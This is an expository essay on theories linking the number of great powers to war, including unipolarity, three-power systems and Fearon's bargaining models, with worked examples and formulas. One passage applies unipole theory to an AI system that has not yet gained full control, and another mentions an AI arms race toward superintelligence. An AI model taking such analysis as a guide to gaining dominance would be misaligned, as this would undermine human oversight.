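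Russian planners had wanted to finish mobilizing before they attacked, until they came to think that France might fall first. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its army was ready and lost 100,000 men in the encirclement at Tannenberg. Britain, protected by the Channel, could wait to see what happened, and at first committed only about four divisions.

By the 1930s the memory of trench warfare had persuaded most governments that defense was stronger than attack. Britain and France each tried to leave more of the burden of containing Germany to the other. Stalin expected both to hold out long without Soviet help, and the fall of France in 1940 stunned him. Hitler could therefore take his victims one at a time, including Czechoslovakia, which had 34 divisions and the Skoda arms works but which nobody defended.

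According to Christensen and Snyder, governments before both world wars believed almost the opposite of the truth about whether attack or defense had the advantage. Defense had the advantage in 1914, and conditions in the late 1930s were much better for an attacker. A multipolar world with accurate beliefs about weapons might therefore have avoided at least some of the damage, so the number of powers seems less decisive than in Waltz's account.

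Some historians explain the buck-passing of the 1930s by Western distrust of communism. Christensen and Snyder reply that ideological differences did not stop republican France and autocratic Russia from forming a close alliance before 1914. Still, they built their theory to fit two wars. *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) uses newer research on how allies restrain one another to argue that chain-ganging did not cause one of them, the First World War.

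Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, applies the theory to present-day American alliances in Asia and expects the allies to lose their room to hedge between Washington and Beijing.

Neither failure should occur with two superpowers. A superpower can survive the loss of any ally, so it need not follow one into war, and its allies are too weak to face the other superpower on its behalf. Christensen and Snyder accept this logic but think bipolarity only makes these failures less likely, since domestic politics and bad ideas can still cause them.

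### When one of two equals is declining

Dale Copeland (1996), in *Neorealism and the Myth of Bipolar Stability*, objected that Waltz and Mearsheimer look at the balance of power at one moment and ignore where it is heading. In Copeland's theory, major wars usually begin when a leading military power expects a deep and irreversible decline and decides to fight while it still can.

How strong a declining leader must be before it attacks depends on the number of powers. In a multipolar system, it may have to fight everyone else at once, so it will attack only if it is far stronger than any single rival. With two powers, it has only one opponent. Suppose the leader has a 50 percent chance of winning today and expects that to fall to 20 percent in twenty years. If it thinks a war is coming anyway, it should fight now. The rising power might promise never to exploit its future strength, but nothing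 could force it to keep that promise. Equality between the two, which Mearsheimer considers safe, therefore becomes dangerous once one side expects to fall behind.

Copeland's bipolar cases are Sparta's war with Athens in 431 BC, Carthage's with Rome in 218 BC, and France's with the Habsburgs from 1521. His multipolar cases are Germany in 1914 and in 1939, when it was stronger than any one neighbor but feared the growth of Russia.

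Defenders of bipolarity have some answers. Mearsheimer had already acknowledged that Sparta and Athens, and Rome and Carthage, look like warlike bipolar systems, but he thought the ancient record was too incomplete to settle anything. Wayman did not classify the Greek case as bipolar, because Athens and Sparta were both drawn into their allies' quarrel, as powers are expected to be in a multipolar system. Athens could not let Corinth take the navy of its friend Corcyra, and Sparta could not do without Corinth's wealth.

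If a system is bipolar only when both leaders can do without their allies, as this answer requires, the Cold War may be the only clear example, and we can hardly generalize from one case. The Soviet Union declined in the 1980s without starting a major war, but its nuclear arsenal protected it from conquest however weak its economy became, so its restraint is better evidence for deterrence than for bipolarity.

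### Three powers

Theorists usually count three powers as multipolar, but three may be a special case. R. Harrison Wagner argued in 1986 that three roughly equal powers should be very safe. If A attacks B, C must help B, because otherwise A would become too strong for C to resist. Every aggressor would face two opponents, so none of them would attack.

Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, argues the opposite. If two of the three powers combine against the third, it has no one left to ally with. Any friendship between two powers therefore threatens the third's survival.

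Motin also works out who should combine with whom. Suppose the three have strengths of 9, 6 and 3, and the winners divide the loser's strength, with the stronger partner taking more.

| Coalition | Strengths afterward |
| --- | --- |
| Strongest and middle power defeat the weakest | 11 and 7 |
| Strongest and weakest defeat the middle power | 13 and 5 |
| Middle power and weakest defeat the strongest | 12 and 6 |

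The middle power ends with 12 instead of 7 if it joins the weakest. The weakest also gains slightly, with 6 instead of 5, and faces a smaller gap afterward. So Motin expects the two weaker powers to side against the strongest.

The evidence comes from three ancient systems: the eastern Mediterranean after Alexander the Great (281–202 BC), China's Three Kingdoms (AD 214–264), and the late Northern and Southern Dynasties in China (535–577). Motin counts only "central wars", high-intensity wars that involve most of the great powers and may threaten the survival of at least one. There were nine in 174 years, or about one every 19 years. The middle power started seven, the strongest two and the weakest none. In all three systems the weaker two mostly opposed the strongest, though in the last they never formed an open alliance.

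Motin gives one central war every 35 years for bipolar systems, based on six historical cases covering 1,015 years, and one every 39 years for multipolar Europe from 1556 to 1945. Motin's larger dataset gives one every 31 years for bipolar systems and one every 85 years for multipolar ones. This is a problem for Waltz and Mearsheimer, because central wars were more frequent in bipolar systems in both comparisons.

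The figure for three powers is uncertain. If wars occurred at random and independently, nine in 174 years would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 10 years to one in 42, a range that includes the other two averages. Counting the wars also takes judgment. Fighting was so constant in the Three Kingdoms that Motin says the whole period could be considered a single conflict. And since the powers in all three systems were clearly ranked, these cases can't be used to test Wagner's claim about equal powers.

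These cases are more informative about how such systems end. When one power began to collapse, each of the other two rushed to seize its territory before the other could. Both Chinese systems ended with one state ruling all of China. In the Mediterranean, Rome intervened and the separate system disappeared. The powers had checked one another for decades, but this did not permanently secure their independence.

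Motin considers today's world tripolar, with China, Russia and the United States as the poles, although many scholars would leave Russia out. Three nuclear powers face a problem that two did not, because each may want enough weapons to fight one rival and still deter the other. If all three want this, no set of arsenals will satisfy them all.

### What each camp predicts about frequency and severity

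The two camps partly talk past each other, because the frequency of wars and their severity need not rise and fall together.

| Preferred system | Frequency of war | Severity of war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many powers (Deutsch and Singer) | Lower, because disputes cut across one another | Lower, because divided attention slows escalation |
| Two powers (Waltz and Mearsheimer) | Lower between great powers, because there is one pair and less miscalculation | Lower for wars that begin among allies, because the superpowers can stay out |

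Wayman suggests that Waltz is right about how large wars become, and that Deutsch and Singer are right about how often they start. "Bipolar" can mean that two states hold most of the strength, or that all states have joined one of two hostile blocs. Waltz's argument is mostly about strength. Two self-sufficient powers don't need their allies, so a war that starts among the allies should stay small. Deutsch and Singer are mostly concerned with blocs. When every state has joined one, nobody is left to mediate, and wars should start more often.

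The distribution of strength and the pattern of alliances can vary separately. Europe in 1914 had several great powers in two opposed alliances, which on this reasoning is the worst combination. In the early 1970s two superpowers still held most of the strength, but the blocs around them had loosened. When Wayman tested the two predictions on wars since 1815, both fit the twentieth century, but only the one about strength fit the nineteenth.

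None of this limits the severity of a war between the two superpowers, which would be far worse than anything in the data. No such war happened during the 45 years of the Cold War, but that is weak evidence that one was very unlikely. If the risk had been 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through 45 years without one would have been 64 percent. At that rate, the chance of such a war within three centuries would be about 95 percent.

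## The case that a sole great power brings its own wars

The political scientist Nuno Monteiro accepts much of Wohlforth's case for a single great power, which was mostly about relations among the strongest states. But in his 2011 article, he argues that the sole great power, or *unipole*, will keep going to war with much weaker states.

The argument is that when there are several great powers, a weak state threatened by one can look to another for protection. Such protection is dangerous, because it can turn a local dispute into a confrontation between great powers, but it also makes the threatening state more careful. Under unipolarity no other great power can step in, so the dispute stays small and the unipole can fight without risking a war with another great power.

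Monteiro calls a state a *major power* if it could plausibly avoid defeat in an all-out defensive war against the unipole, which today means having nuclear weapons. All other states are *minor powers*. The distinction separates the states that the unipole can safely attack from those it can't, so it puts North Korea in the same class as China, and Japan in the same class as the tiny island state of Nauru.

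### What the unipole can do

Monteiro distinguishes three strategies by how the unipole treats the status quo, meaning existing borders, alliances and the distribution of power.

| Strategy | The unipole's aim | Wars to expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defensive dominance | To keep the status quo | The unipole against minor powers that arm themselves or test its limits |
| Offensive dominance | To change the status quo in its own favor | The unipole against minor powers that reject its demands or arm themselves |
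| Disengagement | To stay out of other regions | Major and minor powers against one another |

A new unipole will probably choose some form of dominance, because it inherits alliances from the previous era and nobody can stop it from trying to improve its position. It can also mix strategies, as the United States did in the 1990s when it mostly defended the status quo but largely left Africa alone after withdrawing from Somalia in 1994.

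The clearest example of offensive dominance is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States launched to replace a hostile government with a friendly one and to end Iraq's supposed weapons programs. Saddam Hussein hoped that France or Russia would prevent the war, or that American casualties would turn the public against it. France, Russia and China opposed the invasion at the United Nations but did little to stop it.

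Disengagement would keep the unipole out of war only if it withdrew completely and from every region. If it kept some bases or alliances, weak states would still have to worry about its return. The regions it left would have their own rivalries, with no outside power to restrain them. The United States has never tried such a complete withdrawal, so there is no evidence of how it would turn out.

The categories can be hard to apply. Monteiro's article treats the 1999 Kosovo war as a result of defensive dominance, while his 2014 book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, treats it as a case of offensive dominance. If one war can illustrate either strategy, it is hard to test what each strategy leads to.

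### Why a defensive power attacks

Monteiro claims that a unipole will end up fighting if it wants to change the world and, more surprisingly, even if it only wants to preserve the world as it is.

Most weak states will go along with the sole great power, but some won't, especially those whose local rivals are its allies and those that find the existing situation intolerable. Japan in 1941, and Egypt and Syria in 1973, attacked enemies they knew to be stronger because they could not accept things as they were. A weak state that resists the sole great power has no protector and cannot be sure what that power will do next, because even if the current government in Washington means no harm, the next one might.

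Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a state sees a 30 percent chance that the unipole will overthrow its government within twenty years if it stays unarmed. If it secretly builds a nuclear weapon, there is a 20 percent chance that the unipole finds out and attacks first, but once it has the weapon it is almost completely safe, so building is the safer choice. If another great power offered protection that cut the risk of overthrow to 10 percent, staying unarmed would be safer.

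Suppose the unipole expects 20 units of harm from a war now and 50 from living with a nuclear-armed enemy. It will attack if it discovers the weak state's nuclear program in time. But if another great power might join the war, the expected harm from attacking could rise to 100, and the unipole would hold back. The lack of a protector therefore gives the weak state more reason to arm and the unipole more reason to attack.

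A weak state and the unipole would both be better off if the weak state stayed unarmed and the unipole left it alone, but neither can prove it will keep such a bargain. Theorists call this a *commitment problem*. If the weak state gives up its weapons program, it is helpless if the unipole changes its mind.

War can also start because a weak state misjudges how much change the unipole will tolerate. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 believing the United States would accept it. Iraq's foreign minister later said the war would never have happened if the Soviet Union had still been Iraq's patron. In 1999 Serbia counted on Russian support, but Russia eventually pressed it to accept NATO's terms.

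Each war can encourage others. Two weeks after Baghdad fell in 2003, North Korean officials told the United States that their country had nuclear weapons. A war also ties up the sole great power's forces, which may give other states an opportunity to fight. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir while the United States was busy in Kosovo, though Monteiro notes that Pakistan had begun planning the operation years earlier.

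### Objections to the mechanism

In a 2015 debate with Monteiro about his book (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3*), Michael Beckley pointed out that no country had started a new nuclear weapons program since 1991. Every weak state in Monteiro's account began its program during the Cold War, when it could in principle have found a protector. Beckley thought that states wanted the bomb mainly because of local enemies, and that a sole great power had less reason than a Cold War superpower to care about weak states, because no rival stood to gain from their defiance.

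Monteiro replied that Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea already had nuclear programs when the Cold War ended, so few hostile states were left to start one. Of these four, only North Korea, which could do terrible damage to South Korea in a war, got the bomb. The United States invaded Iraq, Libya gave up its program soon afterward, and Iran had by then agreed to a freeze. This answers the point about new programs but leaves little evidence for the mechanism. By Monteiro's own account, fear of nuclear proliferation explains only one major American war in 25 years, the one in Iraq.

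Jeffrey Taliaferro asked why the United States attacked Iraq, whose programs were largely defunct, and not Iran, which was getting stronger and had an active one. Monteiro answered that the attacks of September 11, 2001 made Washington less willing to live with uncertainty about Iraq. This is plausible, but it depends on an event outside the theory. Iraq's lack of a protector better explains why the United States could attack than why it chose to.

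Christopher Layne agreed that unipolarity brings wars but gave a simpler reason, the "unipole's temptation". He argued that a state with overwhelming force and nobody to restrain it will use that force often, partly to show others that resistance is useless. In Monteiro's version, better reassurance could prevent some of these wars, whereas in Layne's the unipole would have to restrain itself. Monteiro objected that a constant temptation cannot explain why wars happen at some times and not others. He added that even a very strong state would prefer concessions to a fight, so a theory must also explain why weak states refuse to make them. One reason is that giving in once may lead to further demands.

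### Counting the wars

Monteiro uses the Correlates of War list of wars between states, except that he counts only the United States and the Soviet Union as great powers from 1946 to 1989, and only the United States after that. A *great-power year* is one great power existing for one year, so a year with six great powers adds six to the total. A *system-year* is one calendar year, however many great powers there are. The last three rows below recalculate his figures by system-year.

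| | Multipolarity, 1816–1945 | Bipolarity, 1946–1989 | Unipolarity, 1990–2011 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Great-power years at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per 100 great-power years | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |
| System-years | 130 | 44 | 22 |
| Wars per 100 system-years | 25 | 7 | 18 |
| Approximate 95% interval for that rate | 17 to 36 | 1 to 20 | 5 to 47 |

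Unipolarity looks more than four times as warlike as bipolarity or multipolarity if we count war per great power per year. If we count it per year, regardless of how many great powers there were, multipolarity looks the most warlike and bipolarity the least.

The ranking changes because the multipolar period had about six great powers at a time. A war involving at least one of them began about every four years, but those wars were spread over six states. After 1989, such a war began every five and a half years, and the United States fought in all of them. The first measure is how often a typical great power goes to war, and the second is how often a war involving any great power begins. The second is more relevant to total risk to humanity.

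The intervals show how little a handful of wars can tell us. They assume that wars begin independently at a constant average rate $\lambda$, so that the chance of seeing $k$ wars in $T$ years is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda T}(\lambda T)^k}{k!}.$$

Under a Poisson distribution, the four wars in 22 years are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one war every 20 years to almost one every two years. The intervals for all three systems overlap, and the one for unipolarity contains the observed rates of the other two.

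Overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are equal, so it helps to compare the periods directly. If bipolarity and unipolarity had the same true rate, four or more of their seven wars would fall in the unipolar years about 17 percent of the time, so the observed split is weak evidence of a difference. The evidence that multipolarity and bipolarity differ is stronger. If their rates were equal, three or fewer of their 36 wars would fall in the bipolar years only about 1 percent of the time.

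However, this contrast depends on which states count as great powers. Italy is counted before 1945, but Britain, France and China are not counted afterward, even though the Correlates of War project still lists them as major powers. Including them would add at least the 1956 Suez war, the 1962 war between China and India, China's 1979 invasion of Vietnam and the 1982 Falklands War. The bipolar rate would then be at least 16 per 100 years, close to the unipolar rate.

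The figure of 59 percent also depends on what counts as a year of war. The 13 years counted are 1991, 1999 and every year from 2001 to 2011, when American forces were in Afghanistan or Iraq. But the governments they had invaded to remove fell quickly, Iraq's within three weeks, and the long wars that followed were against insurgents. The United States fought another country's government in only four of those years (1991, 1999, 2001 and 2003), which is 18 percent of the whole period, the same share as for great powers under multipolarity.

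In the 2015 exchange, Monteiro called attempts to rank the three systems by how often wars occur under each "futile", because wars are too rare. The figures are better evidence against the idea that unipolarity keeps the unipole itself at peace.

### Wohlforth's reply

In his 2012 response, Wohlforth insisted that the unipolar period was the most peaceful on record. He listed other ways to measure war:

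- the number of wars
- the number of people killed
- the chance that any given state is at war in a given year
- the size or cost of armed forces relative to population or economic output
- the chance that any given person dies in organized violence

He wrote that by all five measures the world had become more peaceful than at any time since the modern state system took shape in the seventeenth century. He thought the last measure was perhaps the best. It is also the closest of the five to what matters for existential risk, though a low death rate over two decades is little evidence of how likely a rare catastrophe is.

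Wohlforth called Monteiro's measures "a very convoluted way to say" Iraq and Afghanistan, because the counterinsurgency campaigns there accounted for more than 90 percent of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990. He doubted that a theory about states' incentives could explain long fights against non-state groups. He also questioned whether weak states are safer with a great-power protector, since many scholars think superpower support made regional wars deadlier during the Cold War.

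Monteiro (2014) partly concedes the point in *The Sources of Conflict under Unipolarity*, describing a relatively low level of conflict overall alongside unusually high American military activity. A world can have fewer wars and deaths even while its strongest state fights more often than before.

Unipolarity may not have caused the low death rate after 1990, because many other things changed in the same decades. Wohlforth was also writing in 2012, before the worst years of the war in Syria and the recent wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine, so his ranking needs checking against newer data.

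### American interventions after 1990

Full-scale wars are too rare for much statistical analysis, but smaller uses of force are more common. *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention* (Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft, 2025) compares American interventions from 1945 to 1990 with those after 1990. It uses the Military Intervention Project, a dataset that covers 1776 to 2019 and includes threats of force, displays of force, uses of force and wars.

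Kushi and Toft (2023), in *Introducing the Military Intervention Project*, report almost 400 US military interventions since 1776, about twice as many as in the leading older dataset. More than a quarter took place after the Cold War. Countercurrents' *Why US Military Interventions Abroad Increased at a Time When Risks Decreased* (2024) divides the same data by period, with about 193 interventions up to 1945 (or roughly one a year), 86 during the Cold War (or about two a year) and 114 afterward (or about 3.4 a year).

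A simple comparison of averages could mislead, because interventions come in streaks. One operation often leads to another, so ten in a decade may reflect only one or two separate decisions to get involved. Hägerdal and colleagues dealt with this by using ARIMAX models, which predict each year's figure from earlier years and from outside influences. A simplified version is

$$y_t = c + \phi y_{t-1} + \theta\varepsilon_{t-1} + \gamma z_t + \beta P_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

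Here $y_t$ is the number of interventions in year $t$, $c$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_t$ is that year's random shock. The terms with $\phi$ and $\theta$ account for the previous year's influence, and $z_t$ stands for other possible causes. $P_t$ is 0 during the Cold War and 1 afterward. If the rise were just a run of high years, each influenced by the one before, or the result of the other causes, the estimate of $\beta$ should be close to zero.

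Hägerdal and colleagues found a statistically significant increase after 1990 and concluded that unipolarity may push the leading state into more military disputes, "although not necessarily the system as a whole". This supports Monteiro's claim about the leading state but doesn't contradict Wohlforth's claim about the world.

The model can show that something changed around 1990, but attributing the change to unipolarity is harder. The data contain only one switch from two poles to one, and anything else that changed at about the same time could produce the same result. American intervention was also increasing long before 1990. *The Roots of Washington's Addiction to Military Force* (Toft and Kushi 2023) describes how the United States grew more comfortable with force over its history, and traces its global role to the two world wars. In the Countercurrents figures, the yearly rate of intervention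 rose by about 70 percent after 1945, when the world became bipolar. Unipolarity may have added to a trend that was already under way.

### Where the theory stops

Monteiro limits his theory to a unipole that is very strong but cannot control every other state. If it came to control the external behavior of all other states, he writes, "My theory would no longer apply." Weak states could then no longer arm themselves against the unipole's wishes. In his account, a unipole might gain this control if it could destroy every other state's nuclear forces in a single first strike. Unipolarity could also end if every weak state resisted by getting nuclear weapons, because the unipole's lead would then matter much less.

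A guardian that could prevent every challenge would be beyond this line, so we cannot infer from the American record after 1990 how often it would use force. The theory is more relevant to a powerful state or AI system that has not yet gained full control. Others could still arm against it, and they would have a reason to do so quickly if they thought they would soon lose the chance.

Monteiro thinks more power does not always bring a sole great power more influence. The further ahead it is, the more others have to fear from it, and the more restraint it needs to show to avoid war.

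### Has unipolarity ended?

Layne and Waltz had a different objection to Wohlforth, that unipolarity would not last long enough for its peacefulness to matter much. In 1993 Layne predicted that it would give way to multipolarity between 2000 and 2010, and Waltz expected Germany and Japan to become great powers again. They reasoned that even a well-behaved leader makes other states uneasy, because those states cannot know how it will behave later, and that they build up their own strength in response.

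Germany and Japan did not do this. Monteiro's 2014 book suggests why other strong states might not either. A country with a nuclear arsenal is already protected from conquest, so it has little need to match the unipole's conventional forces, provided that the unipole accepts its economic growth and leaves its region alone. Monteiro noted that China had kept military spending at about 2 percent of GDP for decades. Beckley replied that China's economy was growing so fast that this still meant a 170 percent increase in military spending in ten years.

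Whether China has ended unipolarity depends partly on how one defines a great power. Monteiro says a great power must be able to sustain military operations outside its own region on a scale similar to the strongest state's. By this test, the world would stay unipolar even if China pushed the United States out of East Asia. Layne objected that Prussia and Habsburg Austria were great powers even though they could not send forces overseas. He saw China's economic growth and its bid to dominate East Asia as signs that it had become a great power.

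In 2025 and 2026, many writers treated unipolarity as over or ending. Peter Toft's *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity* (2025) describes a shift toward two poles, the United States and China. Randall Schweller, in a 2026 book, describes the present system as "unbalanced bipolarity", like the one from 1945 to 1970. Defense Priorities (2025), an American think tank that favors a more restrained foreign policy, writes of the unipolar moment in the past tense. Brooks and Wohlforth disagree, arguing that the American lead has shrunk but survives.

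American officials have also changed how they talk. Gvalia and Lebanidze (2026) report in *The Unipolar Delusion* that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called unipolarity "an anomaly" soon after taking office, but they argue that Washington still acts as if nobody could challenge it. In Monteiro's theory, the important question is whether a weak state that the United States threatens can now find a protector. When American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, neither China nor Russia used military force to defend Iran.

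## The case that the number of powers is not what decides

Wohlforth and Monteiro disagree about what a single great power does, but both reason from the number of great powers. Other scholars doubt that this number has much effect of its own. They start by asking why states fight wars that destroy things both sides value, when they could agree beforehand on roughly what the war would have decided.

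### The bargaining account of war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) turned this puzzle into a simple model. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute territory worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 10. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting.

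More generally, let $p$ be A's chance of winning and let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the costs of war as fractions of the prize. Both sides prefer a deal that gives A a share $x$ whenever

$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B.$$

The width of this *bargaining range* is $c_A + c_B$, so it depends only on the costs. If A's chance of winning were 0.8, the range would move to between 70 and 90 but would be just as wide. Relative strength affects who gets more of the territory, but the model gives no reason to expect war to be more common between equal states than between unequal ones, or the reverse.

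The model assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling and that the prize can be divided. A throne can't be divided between two princes, but Fearon thinks truly indivisible prizes are rare, because states can pay each other, trade one issue for another, or even draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts.

Fearon also thinks the usual argument from anarchy is incomplete. Without a world government, nothing stops states from fighting, but that doesn't explain why they would choose a destructive war over a deal. Fearon finds two explanations convincing: private information and commitment problems.

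### Private information

Suppose A thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning, while B thinks its own chance is 70 percent. A will not accept less than 50 and B will not accept less than 60, so no division of 100 can satisfy them both.

Two powers that misjudge each other could correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to lie. Suppose A knows the odds of winning a war but not how much B would suffer in one. B's losses from fighting are equally likely to be 5 or 30. If A demands 65, B will accept either way. If A demands 90, B will accept only if its losses would be 30. Otherwise there will be a war, from which A expects 50. The larger demand is worth $0.5 \times 90 + 0.5 \times 50 = 70$ to A on average, which is more than 65, so A takes a 50 percent risk of war. B could try to prevent this by saying that its losses would be only 5, but it would say so in either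 case, so A has no reason to believe it.

Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had told them this, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan. Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan attacked.

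### Commitment problems

A commitment problem can cause war even when neither side has secrets. Suppose the territory now yields 100 every year. A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war this year and a 0.9 chance from next year onward. War has a one-time cost of 10 for each side, and the winner keeps the territory forever. Both states value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, so the whole stream of income is worth 1,000 today.

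If B fights now, it can expect $0.4 \times 1{,}000 - 10 = 390$. If it waits, A will be able to demand 91 a year, because by then B would rather accept 9 a year than fight. Even if A gives B all 100 this year, B's total from waiting is only $100 + 0.9 \times 90 = 181$, so B prefers war now.

A permanent split of 60 to 40 would have been better for both than fighting, giving A 600 and B 400 instead of 590 and 390. But A cannot prove that it will still accept 60 once it can get 91.

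If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are A's chances of winning now and later, and $\delta$ is the weight that B gives to next year compared with this one, B prefers war now when

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c_B(1-\delta)^2.$$

With these numbers, B fights if $\delta$ is above about 0.68. A more short-sighted B would take the 100 this year and accept a bad deal later.

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If A's chance rose from 0.6 to 0.9 over thirty years, at one percentage point a year, B would never have a reason to fight, because A could make up for each small loss with a concession in the same year. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid shifts in power are the common element in several kinds of war that look different:

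- preventive war, in which a declining state attacks before it gets weaker, as in the example
- preemptive war, in which whoever strikes first has a better chance of winning
- war over things that are themselves a source of strength, such as a strategic border

In the preemptive case, suppose that A would win 75 percent of the time if it struck first but only 45 percent of the time if B did. A then needs 65 of the 100 at stake to be content with peace and B needs 45, so no division can satisfy both. Fearon doubts that this often causes war by itself. The leaders of 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years.

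Finland faced a problem of the third kind in 1939, when Stalin demanded some small islands near Leningrad. The Finns might have preferred to give up a few islands rather than fight, but they refused because they feared Stalin would use the advantage to demand more.

In the usual account of preventive war, such as Copeland's, a declining leader fights because it thinks war is coming anyway, but in Fearon's model B fights because it expects a bad peace. In 1914 German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would be free to act as it liked in the Balkans, which could break up Austria-Hungary. They could not have relied on a Russian promise of restraint, because Russia could have broken it once it was stronger. Fearon doesn't think this problem alone caused the war, since the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He suggests that it made them more willing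 to risk war.

Powell thinks researchers have relied too much on private information to explain war. If secrecy were the only problem, states would become more willing to settle as they learned about each other. But as British leaders became more certain about Hitler's aims in 1939, they became less willing to settle, because they increasingly doubted that any concession would satisfy him. Long civil wars are also hard to explain by secrecy, because each side knows the other well after a few years. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

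In a world state, every war would be a civil war. Rebels who disarm must trust the government not to punish them later, so a central authority can have commitment problems with its own subjects even if it enforces agreements among them.

Powell describes another cause of war, the cost of deterrence, which can lead a state to fight even without secrets or a shift in power. Suppose deterring a rival costs a state 4 a year, or 40 in present value at the same $\delta$ of 0.9, while a war to remove the threat would cost it 25 on average. The state may then prefer to fight once rather than pay for deterrence forever.

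### What the number of powers can still do

None of these examples depends on how many other powers exist. Fearon concludes that anyone who blames multipolarity for a war must show that it created an information or commitment problem the states could not solve.

We can restate most of the arguments about polarity as arguments about private information or commitment. Waltz worries that states in a multipolar world will miscalculate because they don't know who will join a war, which is a problem of private information. Wohlforth's sole great power reduces that problem, because everyone knows who would win. In Monteiro's theory, though, the same power has a worse commitment problem with weak states. Copeland's declining leader has a commitment problem with its rising rival.

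The bargaining account implies that a change in the number of powers can weaken one cause of war and strengthen another, and that the overall effect could go either way, so it does not prove that polarity is irrelevant. The model also has only two states, so it cannot test arguments about coalitions. Its most important lesson for an AI arms race is about speed. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two causes to the period before one state develops superintelligence.

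### Strength and benefits

In an earlier article, Powell asked whether equal or unequal power is safer. A weaker state is more likely to give in to any particular demand, which favors peace, but its stronger opponent will also demand more, which favors war. Organski emphasized the weaker state's willingness to give in, while believers in a balance of power emphasized the stronger state's larger demands.

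*Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) includes both effects in a model in which two states, A and B, make offers and counteroffers, and neither knows how much the other would mind a war. In the model, the risk of war depends on the gap between a state's strength and what it already has. If A holds half the territory and would win half the time, it has nothing to gain from a war that brings any losses. If A holds half but would win 90 percent of the time, it has a reason to threaten war, and B may offer too little to satisfy it.

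Let $q$ be the share of the territory that A holds now. In Powell's simplest case, the probability of war is

$$|p-q| - |p-q|^2$$

as long as the gap is no more than a half, and it stays at 25 percent for larger gaps.

| A's chance of winning | Risk of war if A holds 50 percent | Risk of war if A holds 90 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 percent | 0 | 24 percent |
| 70 percent | 16 percent | 16 percent |
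| 90 percent | 24 percent | 0 |

Equal strength carries no risk of war in one column and the highest risk in the other. The percentages depend on Powell's assumption that each side's cost of fighting could be anything from zero to the value of the whole territory, so they aren't estimates of real risks. But the result that the risk is lowest when strength matches benefits holds whatever the states believe about each other's costs, provided they don't like gambling.

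This is close to Gilpin's theory, in which wars come when a leader's privileges have outlasted its strength. It might also explain why statistical studies disagree about whether equal power is safer. Of the studies Powell lists, some found equality safer, some found it more dangerous and some found no relationship. Powell points out that they generally did not control for how satisfied the states were with what they had. That is a fair criticism, but Powell had no good way to measure satisfaction either. Power transition theory has the same difficulty measuring the dissatisfaction of challengers.

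The result also depends on the rules of the bargaining. Powell notes that Fearon had found no relationship between relative strength and war in a model where one state seizes something and the other must accept it or fight. Powell's model also keeps strength fixed, so it leaves out the sudden shifts in strength that he later considered very important.

### Leaders' attitudes to risk

Deutsch and Singer thought the uncertainty of a multipolar world would make leaders cautious, while Waltz thought it would lead them into mistakes. Bueno de Mesquita (1978) pointed out in *Systemic Polarization and the Occurrence and Duration of War* that such theories rest on an unstated assumption that leaders in general either avoid risks or welcome them.

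Suppose a leader can have 45 for certain or fight a war with an even chance of ending up with 90 or −10. The war is worth 40 on average, so a cautious leader will take the 45. A leader who likes gambling may prefer to fight. If some leaders are cautious and others are gamblers, greater uncertainty will deter some wars and cause others, so there may be no overall relationship between the number of powers and war.

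Bueno de Mesquita also argued that uncertainty comes from changes in the structure of the system, since leaders can get used to any structure that lasts. He tested these ideas on about 150 years of wars, measuring the number of poles, how tightly each bloc held together and how separate the blocs were. He found no support for the usual claims about polarity, but twentieth-century wars were closely linked to increases in the tightness of blocs. This fits the suggestion, made in the debate over bipolarity, that alliances and the number of great powers have separate effects.

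Huth, Bennett and Gelpi (1992), in *System Uncertainty, Risk Propensity, and International Conflict among the Great Powers*, tested whether the effect of uncertainty depends on leaders' willingness to take risks, and found that it did among pairs of rival great powers from 1816 to 1975. They measured that willingness using prospect theory, which is based on the finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people gamble more readily to avoid a loss than to make a gain. The outcome they studied was the start of a militarized dispute, which can be as minor as a threat of force, so the result may not hold for large wars.

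Other evidence suggests that caution is more common. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) describes a study that counted all the states that might plausibly join a war, gave more weight to the stronger ones, and found that states avoid starting wars when these outsiders make victory uncertain. This supports Deutsch and Singer, at least for the average leader. But the wars that matter most for existential risk may depend on unusual leaders. Fearon names Hitler as a possible example of a real gambler.

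### Rival explanations of the peace since 1945

Levy (2002) reports in *War and Peace* that wars between great powers averaged one per decade over the past five centuries, but became much less frequent and more severe over time. Only three occurred in the twentieth century, and arguably none after 1945, the longest such peace in 500 years.

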